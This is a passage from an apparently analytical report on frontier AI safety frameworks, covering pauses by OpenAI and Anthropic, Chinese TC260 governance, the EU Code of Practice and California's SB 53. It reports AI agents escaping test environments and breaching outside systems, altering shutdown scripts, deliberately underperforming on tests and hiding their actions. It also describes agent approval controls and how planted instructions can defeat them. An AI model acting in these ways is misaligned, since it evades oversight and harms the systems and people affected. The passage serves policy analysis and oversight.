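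Rivals might stop too. thezvi thinks that a firm commitment from Anthropic put more pressure on other companies than its new recommendations do. There was some interest in joint action in the autumn of 2026. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Sam Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with other laboratories. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as supporters of the slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for. But Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump disagreed with the call, and none of its supporters was obliged to act. Anthropic can fairly say that it tried a binding promise for two and a half years and its competitors didn't make the same sacrifice.

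The third premise depends on what a company does with its lead. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that responsible companies start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy good practices to attract staff and customers. He says this works best when the responsible company is in the lead, and that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can have some influence on others without leading.

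Those two concessions seriously weaken the premise. If a company can set an example from second place, leading is justified only if the extra influence outweighs the extra speed that leading causes. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls this a bad bargain if Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely, but thezvi reasonably asks how Anthropic would find that out in time.

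Any frontier developer can also make this argument by describing itself as the careful one, and if they all do, none of them pauses. An exception for companies that are clearly ahead is supposed to prevent this, but outsiders can't easily check who is ahead when the strongest models are unreleased. Companies don't know what their rivals have in training either, so a leader that prefers to continue will always have some reason to think the race is close.

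*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), concludes that, on balance, it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. In GovAI's view, whether the change does good overall will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. This seems right but incomplete, because people who had made decisions relying on the stronger commitments lost something when Anthropic dropped them, and they will find the next ones harder to believe.

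### Relaxing safeguards after a rival's release

Some frameworks also let a developer weaken its safeguards, without stopping anything, once a rival has released a comparable model. These clauses rest on marginal risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows this if a rival releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. OpenAI must then:

- rigorously confirm that this has happened;
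- judge that weaker safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledge the change;
- stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support that claim.

Anthropic's version 2.2 had a similar exception, but in using it the company would also have acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the American government to regulate. Version 3.0 gives more weight to competitors' behaviour as a standard. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic will at least match rivals' strong safety measures unless it tries hard to do so and fails, in which case it won't let the failure delay it.

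The argument for relaxing safeguards assumes that people refused by one company's model can use a rival's. This assumption is safer for an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw, than for a hosted one. A rival might fix its hosted model's filters or close the service a month later, leaving the company that relaxed its own safeguards with the weakest safeguards on the market. The argument doesn't apply to a model's own misbehaviour, because one company's agent is no safer when a rival's agent is likely to escape from a test.

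Defenders of the clauses also argue that strict safeguards deprive honest users of a useful tool while criminals use something else. A developer can reduce this harm by giving vetted users more access, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber abilities, and keeping the safeguards for everyone else.

Finally, protection could fall a lot even under OpenAI's conditions, although defenders say the added risk is small. If a company blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a similar model that blocks 90%, the company could drop to 91% and still be more protective than its rival, but nine times as many dangerous requests would get through. OpenAI's condition about overall risk might rule this out. However, the framework gives no figure for how much risk is too much, so the company would have to use its own judgement while a competitor was taking its customers. Koessler and colleagues' warning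 about risk accumulating from one release to the next also applies. A company that uses such a clause should at least say when it will restore the old safeguards.

### Which pauses a framework required

Companies stopped or delayed important work several times in the second half of 2026, which gives the clauses their first serious test.

| Date | What stopped | Reported reason | Did a framework require it? |
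|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI's work on Astra that fell short of new safeguards | Astra might have reached Critical for cybersecurity | Yes, if OpenAI treated the threshold as crossed |
| Announced 18 August | About two weeks of OpenAI's reinforcement learning for deployment, and its largest training run | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's abilities | Perhaps in part |
| September | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | Agents had got round their restrictions | No threshold named |
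| Late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' safety concerns | Unclear |
| Announced 30 November | Pre-training of Anthropic's next frontier model, until January | Higher standards before training | No |

The framework did nothing to prevent the breach of Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had underestimated the model, so the condition for stronger safeguards never seemed to be met. Constantin quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying, "For AI, you should expect the unexpected." This is good advice, but it is hard to reconcile with a policy that adds safeguards only in response to a predicted ability.

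OpenAI's work on Astra is the clearest case of a company applying a stopping clause. OpenAI paused only the work that did not meet its new safeguard requirements. A stricter reading of the clause would have required it to stop all further development until it had settled on adequate safeguards, so it matters that OpenAI both wrote the new requirements and decided which work met them.

The pauses that OpenAI announced on 18 August went further. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described them as a response to an unreleased model's escape, with resources moving to safety work. OpenAI also required its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This rule is easier to apply than the Critical threshold because staff only have to compare a new model with one they already know, rather than decide whether it could attack well-defended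 systems.

The September pause had even less to do with thresholds, because OpenAI was responding to what its models had done. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* mentions leaked user images and unauthorised access to government websites, besides the agent that reached an outside chatbot. An agent can do all of this without being more capable than a model the company has already approved. Free Press Journal reports that the company described the competitive disadvantage as real, and complained that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. At the end of November, Webtekno still did not know whether the pause was over.

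Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), a newsletter commentary, relays reports that OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns in testing. OpenAI hasn't published enough information to show whether its framework required this. The framework could have done so if the safeguards weren't good enough, but it is just as possible that executives decided not to sell the model regardless of the framework. By 17 November the company had launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the decision held back one model for weeks but didn't stop the series.

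It is encouraging that OpenAI was willing to stop when its framework didn't clearly require it to. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses, and outsiders had no published condition for judging whether OpenAI restarted too early.

### OpenAI's missing rewrite

OpenAI concluded in August that the Preparedness Framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Constantin reports that most of the document dated from December 2023. OpenAI announced a replacement, but it appears not to have come out by the end of November, more than three months later. The company was therefore still using a policy it had already called out of date when it classed Astra as Critical, released it and stopped training other models.

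OpenAI's essay of 30 November suggests what a new framework might contain, but has no stopping clause for the company itself. Webtekno notes that it also proposes no means of enforcement. Pachocki concedes that perplexity, the measure OpenAI favours for capability thresholds, is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as chain-of-thought reasoning. The figures OpenAI published come from its internal code, so nobody outside can check them. If a future framework tied a halt to perplexity alone, a model could become much more dangerous by reasoning for longer without triggering the halt.

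### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

In November Anthropic reached one of the most important thresholds in its own policy, for AI that speeds up AI research, but did not stop any of its work. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic meets this threshold if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities advance as much in one year as they would in two at the baseline rate.

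The doubling counts only if automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, not just more staff or computing power. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring still greater acceleration. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would have expected without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough, because they may still have to wait just as long for experiments to finish.

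METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research with unusually deep access. The Indian Express reports that employees using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Yet benchmark scores were rising only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it.

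The estimate of 1.9 is too uncertain to show whether progress has doubled. METR's baseline also complicates the comparison, because AI may already have been helping during that period. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, based on her colleagues' findings and the wording of the company's policy.

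Anthropic announced its conclusion in the prospectus for its stock market listing. A version of 2 November said that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. The amendment of 10 November said:

- Anthropic had determined that it had met the threshold;
- it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on current models;
- it was still assessing the data and working out the implications.

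The day before, Anthropic had said in a system card that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, probably hadn't met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card covers one model and the prospectus covers the company's research as a whole. He found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November. Oddly, investors reading the prospectus learned this before the people who follow the company's safety policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short AI-written summary, says the *Financial Times* reported on the eve of the listing that Anthropic had activated part of the policy.

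Acting on a forecast is sensible here because benchmark scores describe research that has already happened. In its prospectus, Anthropic admits that it has in the past noticed an acceleration only afterwards. Its August risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR saw the unredacted version and calculated 1.97 from its figures, so the public statement was accurate but didn't show how close to 2 the number was. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

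A forecast is also harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Zinner notes that the redacted evidence included forecasts for future models. METR could share its main conclusions, which is a valuable check on the company, but readers can't examine the reasoning behind Anthropic's determination.

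Under the policy, Anthropic plans at this threshold to record all critical AI development activity and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models, which it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research, regular alignment assessments and further risk reports with outside review. It had already completed one planned measure, jailbreak testing that outperforms the bug bounty. Anthropic recommends more demanding steps to the industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

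Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar threshold, set at two years of progress in one year. A model that crossed it needed at least the next security standard, which was meant to protect the weights from theft by state-level attackers. If Anthropic hadn't met that standard, it would have had to pause training comparable models. The current policy allows it to continue while it works on its security.

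The Future of Life Institute published a statement on 18 November condemning Anthropic's pursuit of AI that can build its own successors. The signatories included Steven Pinker and a co-founder of Hugging Face. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while presenting self-improvement to investors as a competitive advantage. The claim about investors is Tegmark's own, but Anthropic has to explain why its first response to reaching a threshold for dangerous acceleration was more reports.

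Twelve days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off pre-training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Mathur reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and presented Anthropic's measures as voluntary first steps towards the legislation he wants.

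A six-week delay is a substantial sacrifice in a race this close, and it is evidence against the claim that Anthropic would never give up time for safety. But the delay applies only to the next model. METR traced the acceleration to unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training by October, and Anthropic's researchers can keep using those while they wait until January.

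## How the Shanghai framework relates to governance in China

The Shanghai framework has no legal force. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute and Concordia AI is a private organisation, so neither can order a company to respect the red and yellow lines or punish one that crosses them. The framework can still affect Chinese AI if developers adopt it voluntarily or if officials borrow from it when they write standards and laws.

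### Which Chinese companies have adopted it

Z.AI has come closest to adopting the framework. It helped produce the companion document for open-weight models, but that document gives general advice to open-weight developers and does not commit Z.AI to holding back any particular model. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from Z.AI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

Some companies have changed their practices without publishing a framework. Besides Z.AI's staged release and Moonshot's curbs on cyber offence, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered a new safety department at ByteDance and DeepSeek's work against reward hacking by agents. These steps may well reduce risk, but they don't require a company to decide what level of danger would stop a release. None of the large Chinese developers appears to have tied its releases to the Shanghai framework's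 lines.

More companies have signed the AI Safety Commitments, which a Chinese industry alliance launched in December 2024. The first 17 signatories included Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and support research on frontier safety. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the AI Safety Commitments don't require thresholds for intolerable risk, so a signatory could keep all these promises and still release a very dangerous model.

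### The government-backed framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework has more official standing than the Shanghai framework. The standards committee TC260 writes it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator. Both frameworks have numbered versions, so "Framework 2.0" can refer to either document.

TC260's framework isn't binding either. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compare version 2.0 to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI risk framework, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, called version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee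 AI products. A company can legally ignore both the Shanghai framework and TC260's, but ignoring TC260's is riskier because the company's regulator helped shape it.

TC260 has published a new version every September:

| Version | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Risks within AI technology itself and from its use, including a possible future loss of control |
| 2.0 (2025) | Effects on jobs and ethics, knowledge of weapons, open-weight models, and five levels of risk |
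| 3.0 (2026) | Agents, robots, and signs that AI is starting to improve itself |

Version 2.0 was the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the dangers of open weights, according to Sheehan and Singer. TC260 warned that open weights could make it easier for criminals to train malicious models, but it proposed little beyond better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another. It was more specific about weapons and recommended keeping sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of training.

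In version 3.0, TC260 gives equal weight to development and security but also sets a few minimum requirements for safety. It encourages regulatory sandboxes, controlled settings where companies can try new products and correct mistakes. It also calls for timely action against risks to the public, national security or human survival, and for work on shared rules about catastrophic risk.

Wen thinks officials should set the level of safety measures according to the specific risks that come up during development, rather than look for a fixed balance between safety and innovation. This is closer to requiring sufficient safeguards than to the AI-45° Law, which calls for safety and capability to advance at equal rates. His approach doesn't specify how much protection a given risk requires, and Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric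 and practice."

### Loss of control and self-improvement

TC260 has become more concrete about loss of control with each version of its framework. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a September 2026 Reuters story in The Straits Times, describes the earlier wording. In version 1.0, TC260 said it couldn't rule out that a future AI would acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. In version 2.0, it added that this might follow a sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

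In version 3.0, TC260 describes incidents that have reportedly already happened. Some models altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working. Others recognised a test and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. In other cases, a model broke out of its test environment and into a real outside system to improve its score. TC260 names no company, but the last description closely fits the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

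These are largely the behaviours that Shanghai AI Laboratory looks for in its tests of deception, sandbagging and self-replication.

TC260 writes in the preface to version 3.0 that AI already shows a tendency to accelerate its own progress, with models learning, optimising and improving themselves. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what people can predict and control. Anthropic's policy ties planned measures to a doubling of the pace of progress, but TC260's preface gives no such figure, so two officials who read it could disagree about whether it was time to act.

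Loss of control is also only one of many concerns, and Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in version 2.0. In late 2025, *AI Safety in China* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control linked to artificial general intelligence as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term. That ranking predates the escapes of 2026, and the think tank might rank the risk higher today.

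Version 3.0 is broader still, covering threats to state ideology, the loss of cultural diversity and limits on carbon emissions, according to a 2026 column in OhmyNews, a South Korean news site. TC260 also classes foreign export controls that cut off chips and software as a safety risk within AI itself. A regulator could therefore put much effort into "AI safety" as TC260 uses the term and little into the dangers in the Shanghai framework.

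### The framework for agents

Version 3.0 includes an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. As the OhmyNews column describes it, an organisation should:

- give each agent its own identity;
- grant it only the permissions it needs;
- require a person to approve high-risk actions;
- cancel its credentials and clear up any leftover processes when it goes out of use.

The column compares this to managing an employee, from hiring to departure. The last step addresses the easily forgotten danger that an abandoned agent with a working password could keep acting, or that an attacker could take it over.

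These controls matter because written rules alone are weak protection, as Liu and colleagues found. A compliance adviser makes the same argument in *如何在AI智能体的部署中针对高风险动作设置审批节点*, a Mondaq guide to designing approval steps. An agent may lose track of an instruction during a long task, or an outsider may plant a contrary one in a web page or email. If the software lets the agent make payments, an instruction to ask first won't reliably stop it from paying without approval. The adviser recommends that the system block high-risk actions until someone approves them, and that companies forbid agents from deleting logs or raising their own permissions. Too many approval requests would also be dangerous, because tired staff would start approving them without reading.

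Human approval works best when people can understand an action and have time to consider it. An agent that makes thousands of small changes to a program may never take a step that looks dangerous on its own. TC260's controls are therefore a sensible minimum for today's agents, but they can't replace the Shanghai tests, which are meant to show what an agent could do if its controls failed.

### Five levels and three zones

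TC260's framework and the Shanghai framework both match safeguards to risk, but they grade different things. TC260 grades risk by the setting in which people use an AI system, how intelligent the system is, and how widely people use it. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, translates TC260's five risk levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

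| | TC260's grading | Shanghai framework's zones |
|---|---|---|
| What gets a grade | Mainly an AI application | A model, separately for each area of risk |
| Grades | Five levels | Green, yellow and red |
| Basis | Setting, intelligence and scale | Deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability |
| Who applies it | Regulators adapt it to their industries, and companies put it into practice | Developers, their reviewers or outside evaluators |
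| Result | Measures that fit the level | Stronger safeguards in yellow, suspension in red |

The difference matters most for a powerful model that few people use. Suppose one company runs a news app for 200 million people, and another has an unreleased model that can attack well-defended networks but that only 20 researchers can use. A regulator using TC260's three factors might give the news app the higher grade because more people use it. Under the Shanghai framework, the news app would probably be in the green zone, while the unreleased model might cross the red line for cyber offence.

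TC260's approach suits everyday harms better. A modest model that schedules patients for thousands of hospitals can do a lot of damage through ordinary mistakes, and regulators can see where it operates without testing for rare abilities. Of the three factors, only "level of intelligence" comes close to a capability threshold, and it is much vaguer than asking whether a model can write a working exploit.

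TC260 is turning the grading into a formal standard. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, it issued an open call for organisations to help draft the standard. China Briefing, a business publication, reports that the draft covers risks to computer systems, information, the physical world, people's thinking, and ethics. The strictest applicable grade determines the overall level, so an application with four low grades and one major grade would count as major.

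Officials also differ from the Shanghai framework on who should check the grade. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks (*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, China National Radio's website 央广网, 2026). The Shanghai framework relies on a company's own committees and on evaluators who can publish their findings but can't compel anyone to act. If regulators adopted the Shanghai tests, they could provide the enforcement that the framework lacks.

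### What Chinese law requires

China's binding AI rules mostly cover services that reach the public. Under interim measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies issued in 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must prevent banned content. If its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, it must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. Sheehan and Singer conclude that control over politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, and that privacy, discrimination and jobs have been secondary reasons.

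The measures don't cover a model that a company develops without offering it to the Chinese public. A laboratory could therefore train a model with dangerous cyber abilities and use it internally for months without being subject to them. The measures also wouldn't cover a breach during testing, like the one at Hugging Face.

Newer texts cover more than chatbots, though several are not yet binding:

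| Text | Status | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Binding | A company offers a service to the Chinese public |
| Standards for labelling AI content | In effect | A service produces AI-generated content |
| Trial measures on AI ethics review (March 2026) | Issued by ten ministries | AI work raises ethical concerns |
| Opinions on AI agents (May 2026) | Policy document | Developers and companies build or use agents |
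| Agent safety standard | Mandatory once finished | Details still in drafting |

The ethics measures come close to requiring a decision before release. The compliance adviser on Mondaq recommends using an ethics review to decide whether a company may launch an agent for a particular purpose or give it more autonomy. But the review focuses on human welfare, fairness, privacy and controllability, so a committee might examine a recruitment tool closely and never review a model that is good at hacking.

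The May opinions on AI agents are less binding than news reports have made them sound. Lawyers writing in Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* classify them as a policy document. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* describes mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls for high-risk fields such as healthcare, with self-regulation for low-risk ones, but the stricter duties will need further rules to take effect. The opinions also promote AI, with a target of 70% adoption across major industries by 2027.

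Another version of the Reuters story, in The Standard, reports that the opinions name "operational loss of control" as a risk and call on developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. These duties are useful while an agent is running, but they don't specify when an agent is too dangerous to build or release.

The planned mandatory national standard for AI agents may matter more. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) reported in July that standard setters had published draft safety requirements for how agents interact with one another and with outside tools, soon after approving the project for the mandatory standard. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that the mandatory standard would be the first of its kind worldwide. But if it applies to every agent with access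 to certain tools, weak and highly capable agents could face the same requirements.

Other recent laws add little on frontier risk. *AI Safety in China* found that a 2025 revision, apparently of the Cybersecurity Law, signalled the importance of AI but created no new binding duties for developers. In July 2026 China introduced measures on human-like AI. Sarah Zhao, a lawyer at Rimon Law, groups these with the ethics and agent rules under the principle that AI should not harm, deceive or exploit people. Concordia AI's newsletter reported on new AI export controls in October and judged that they would not end open-weight releases.

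None of the duties described here begins when a model reaches a dangerous capability. A comprehensive AI law could change that. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, said in August that China was speeding up research into broader legislation, and experts had circulated drafts by October. However, the drafts are scholars' proposals, and many academic debates have limited influence on policy, according to Geopolitechs' 2025 commentary *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

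### How close official policy is to the Shanghai approach

Chinese officials now discuss several of the dangers covered in the Shanghai framework. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that AI should "always remain under human control." On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems. Two weeks later, TC260 added similar cases to version 3.0. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, had already argued that version 2.0 brought existential risks into policy. Tse thinks Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but frame and rank them differently.

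All this is probably more than rhetoric for foreign audiences. Sheehan and Singer point out that TC260 released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, although it could have waited a week for the UN General Assembly. TC260 also acted on version 1.0. It published a draft list of standards four months later, and some of the resulting labelling standards were in force by October 2025.

But labelling rules are much easier to enforce, because an inspector can simply check whether a video carries a label. Testing whether a model could help with a biological weapon requires specialists, secure facilities and a decision about how much help is too much. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, told Chinese state media that the country still lacked regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. CAICT's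 *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from the state research institute where Hu Naying works, describes AI defences as exploratory and safety assessment as increasingly difficult. A legal threshold for dangerous capabilities would be hard to enforce until that testing improves.

On present evidence, official policy has moved closer to the Shanghai framework in the risks it addresses, but much less in how it deals with a model that becomes too dangerous. Even TC260's most drastic measures, the "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" of version 2.0, are for stopping a system in an emergency. Under these measures, a developer could switch off an escaping agent, fix one flaw and resume training a stronger version the next day. A suspension in the Shanghai framework's red zone is meant to prevent such further training.

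A duty to stop also faces political resistance. When Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for slower AI development in September, a China Daily editorial called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, CNA reported. Global Times accused Anthropic of following a "Cold War playbook". Suspending one model that crosses a red line is a much smaller step than slowing the whole industry, and Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees some willingness among officials to slow model releases. Still, Chinese officials would find a red line easier to accept if Chinese scientists had drawn it and it also bound American companies.

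## How the frameworks relate to law in the European Union and the United States

Frontier safety frameworks have begun to carry legal weight in the European Union and California. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and many of them have signed a code of practice that requires a framework for doing so. California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. In both places, companies still choose most of their own thresholds.

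### The legal footing of the EU Code

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to cause serious harm across the EU. These are normally models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but the European Commission can add models that used less computation and have comparable abilities. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

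Article 55 does not specify a method for compliance. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* provides one (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Bengio, who had called for regulation at the time of the Seoul commitments, chaired one of the groups that wrote the chapter. The European Commission calls the Code a voluntary tool that companies can use to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The law firm AKD explains in *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Code's other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover every general-purpose model, while the safety chapter covers only models under Article 55.

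Companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The European Commission (2025) keeps a public list of signatories and warns that some may not appear on it immediately.

Article 55 still applies to Meta despite its refusal. Meta has to show by some other method that it has assessed and reduced its models' risks, and its own framework could supply part of the evidence. The same duties apply to a Chinese company that offers a sufficiently powerful model in the EU. The Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, but not for models with systemic risk.

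### What a framework under the Code contains

A signatory's framework has to explain:

- how the company finds risks and develops scenarios for them;
- when it will evaluate a model during training and use;
- its risk tiers, and its criteria for accepting a risk;
- the safeguards it expects to need at each tier;
- when it expects its models to reach the next tier;
- who is responsible for each decision, and whether governments or other outsiders influence it.

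The Code requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for others. According to *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, they must reassess their framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if there is reason to doubt that it is adequate or that they are following it. Before putting a model on the market, they must send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report with the risk analysis and the safeguards.

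Most of this will be familiar to a company that already has a framework. METR (2025) produced a sample framework that anyone can copy, drawing mainly on the Code and partly on METR's own list of common elements. Its section on "similarly safe or safer models" reflects a provision in the Code that lets a company do less work on a model that is no riskier than one that has already gone through the full process. Unlike the clauses that let a company relax safeguards after a rival's release, this provision requires the earlier model to have passed a proper assessment.

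### Risk tiers and the duty to proceed only if risk is acceptable

A risk tier under the Code works much like a capability threshold. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in its analysis of the safety chapter that tiers must be measurable, based on a model's capabilities and fixed in advance. At least one tier must be above what the model can do now, so the company has to prepare for the next level of danger.

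Suppose a company measures cyber risk by how often a model breaks into a set of practice networks (the figures are invented). Tier 1 covers rates up to 10%, tier 2 covers rates up to 40%, and tier 3 covers anything higher. To accept a tier 2 model, the company requires safeguards that stop 95% of attacks. For tier 3, it requires 99.5%.

For example, a new model might break into 38% of the networks, which is a tier 2 result before adding a safety margin. The Code requires a margin to account for the limits of the tests. If the company has set it at five percentage points, it must treat the result as 43% and apply the tier 3 criterion. Safeguards that stop only 97% of attacks don't meet that criterion, so the risk would not be acceptable.

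According to CSET's summary, the Code allows a company to release a model only when all its systemic risks are at acceptable levels. The Code's text also applies this condition to continued development and use. A company that finds a risk unacceptable must restrict the model, hold it back, withdraw it or add safeguards, and then assess it again. This requirement is close to the Shanghai framework's red zone and stricter than Google DeepMind's optional hold.

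However, the company decides how much risk is acceptable, and it can revise its framework before a difficult release. Fixing the criteria beforehand certainly makes it harder for companies to adjust their tolerance when a release is due, though CSET thinks it prevents this altogether. Under the Code, the AI Office, which has legal powers, receives the framework and the reasons for each change, and it can ask why the company changed its limit.

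### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 had no enforcement behind them for their first year. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to:

- demand documents and information from a provider;
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model's source code if necessary;
- require a provider to reduce a systemic risk;
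- restrict a model's sale in the EU, or order its withdrawal or recall;
- fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

By December 2026 it had held these powers for four months, which is too short a time to judge how it will use them.

A company could be fined for breaching the Act, but breaking a promise in its own framework isn't automatically a breach. A signatory that ignored its framework would still lose its main evidence of compliance. It would then have to convince the Commission that it had reduced the risk in some other way, which would be harder if the framework described that risk as unacceptable.

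The Act also applies mainly to models on the European market. A company can keep its strongest model for its own researchers and offer Europeans a weaker one. Signatories to the Code commit to managing risk throughout a model's life, including development, but the Commission's power to order a model's withdrawal from the market is of little use when the model isn't available in the EU.

### California's SB 53

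California's law deals with internal models more directly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. In an analysis for the California State Assembly, committee staff called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach very light-touch.

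The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. According to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, the heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue over $500 million. A small company with a dangerous model is therefore exempt from those duties, but it must still publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents.

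A large developer must, in the words of the bill digest on CalMatters, "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The framework has to describe:

- the thresholds the company uses to recognise a dangerous capability, and how it tests for one;
- its safeguards, and how it judges them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- how it protects model weights;
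- how it uses outside assessors;
- how it draws on national and international standards;
- how it responds to safety incidents and makes sure that staff follow the framework.

*California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, contrasts California's approach with Colorado's AI Act. Colorado regulates high-risk uses of AI, much as China's TC260 grades applications, while California focuses on the development of frontier models.

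SB 53 defines catastrophic risk more precisely than most companies do, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack in which a criminal directs each step with a model's advice doesn't clearly fit any of these, although most frontier safety frameworks would count it as a central case of misuse.

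Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, they must do this every three months by default, but can specify another reasonable schedule. The office should therefore receive some information about models that never go on sale, which most of the voluntary frameworks don't commit developers to providing.

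### Incidents and penalties

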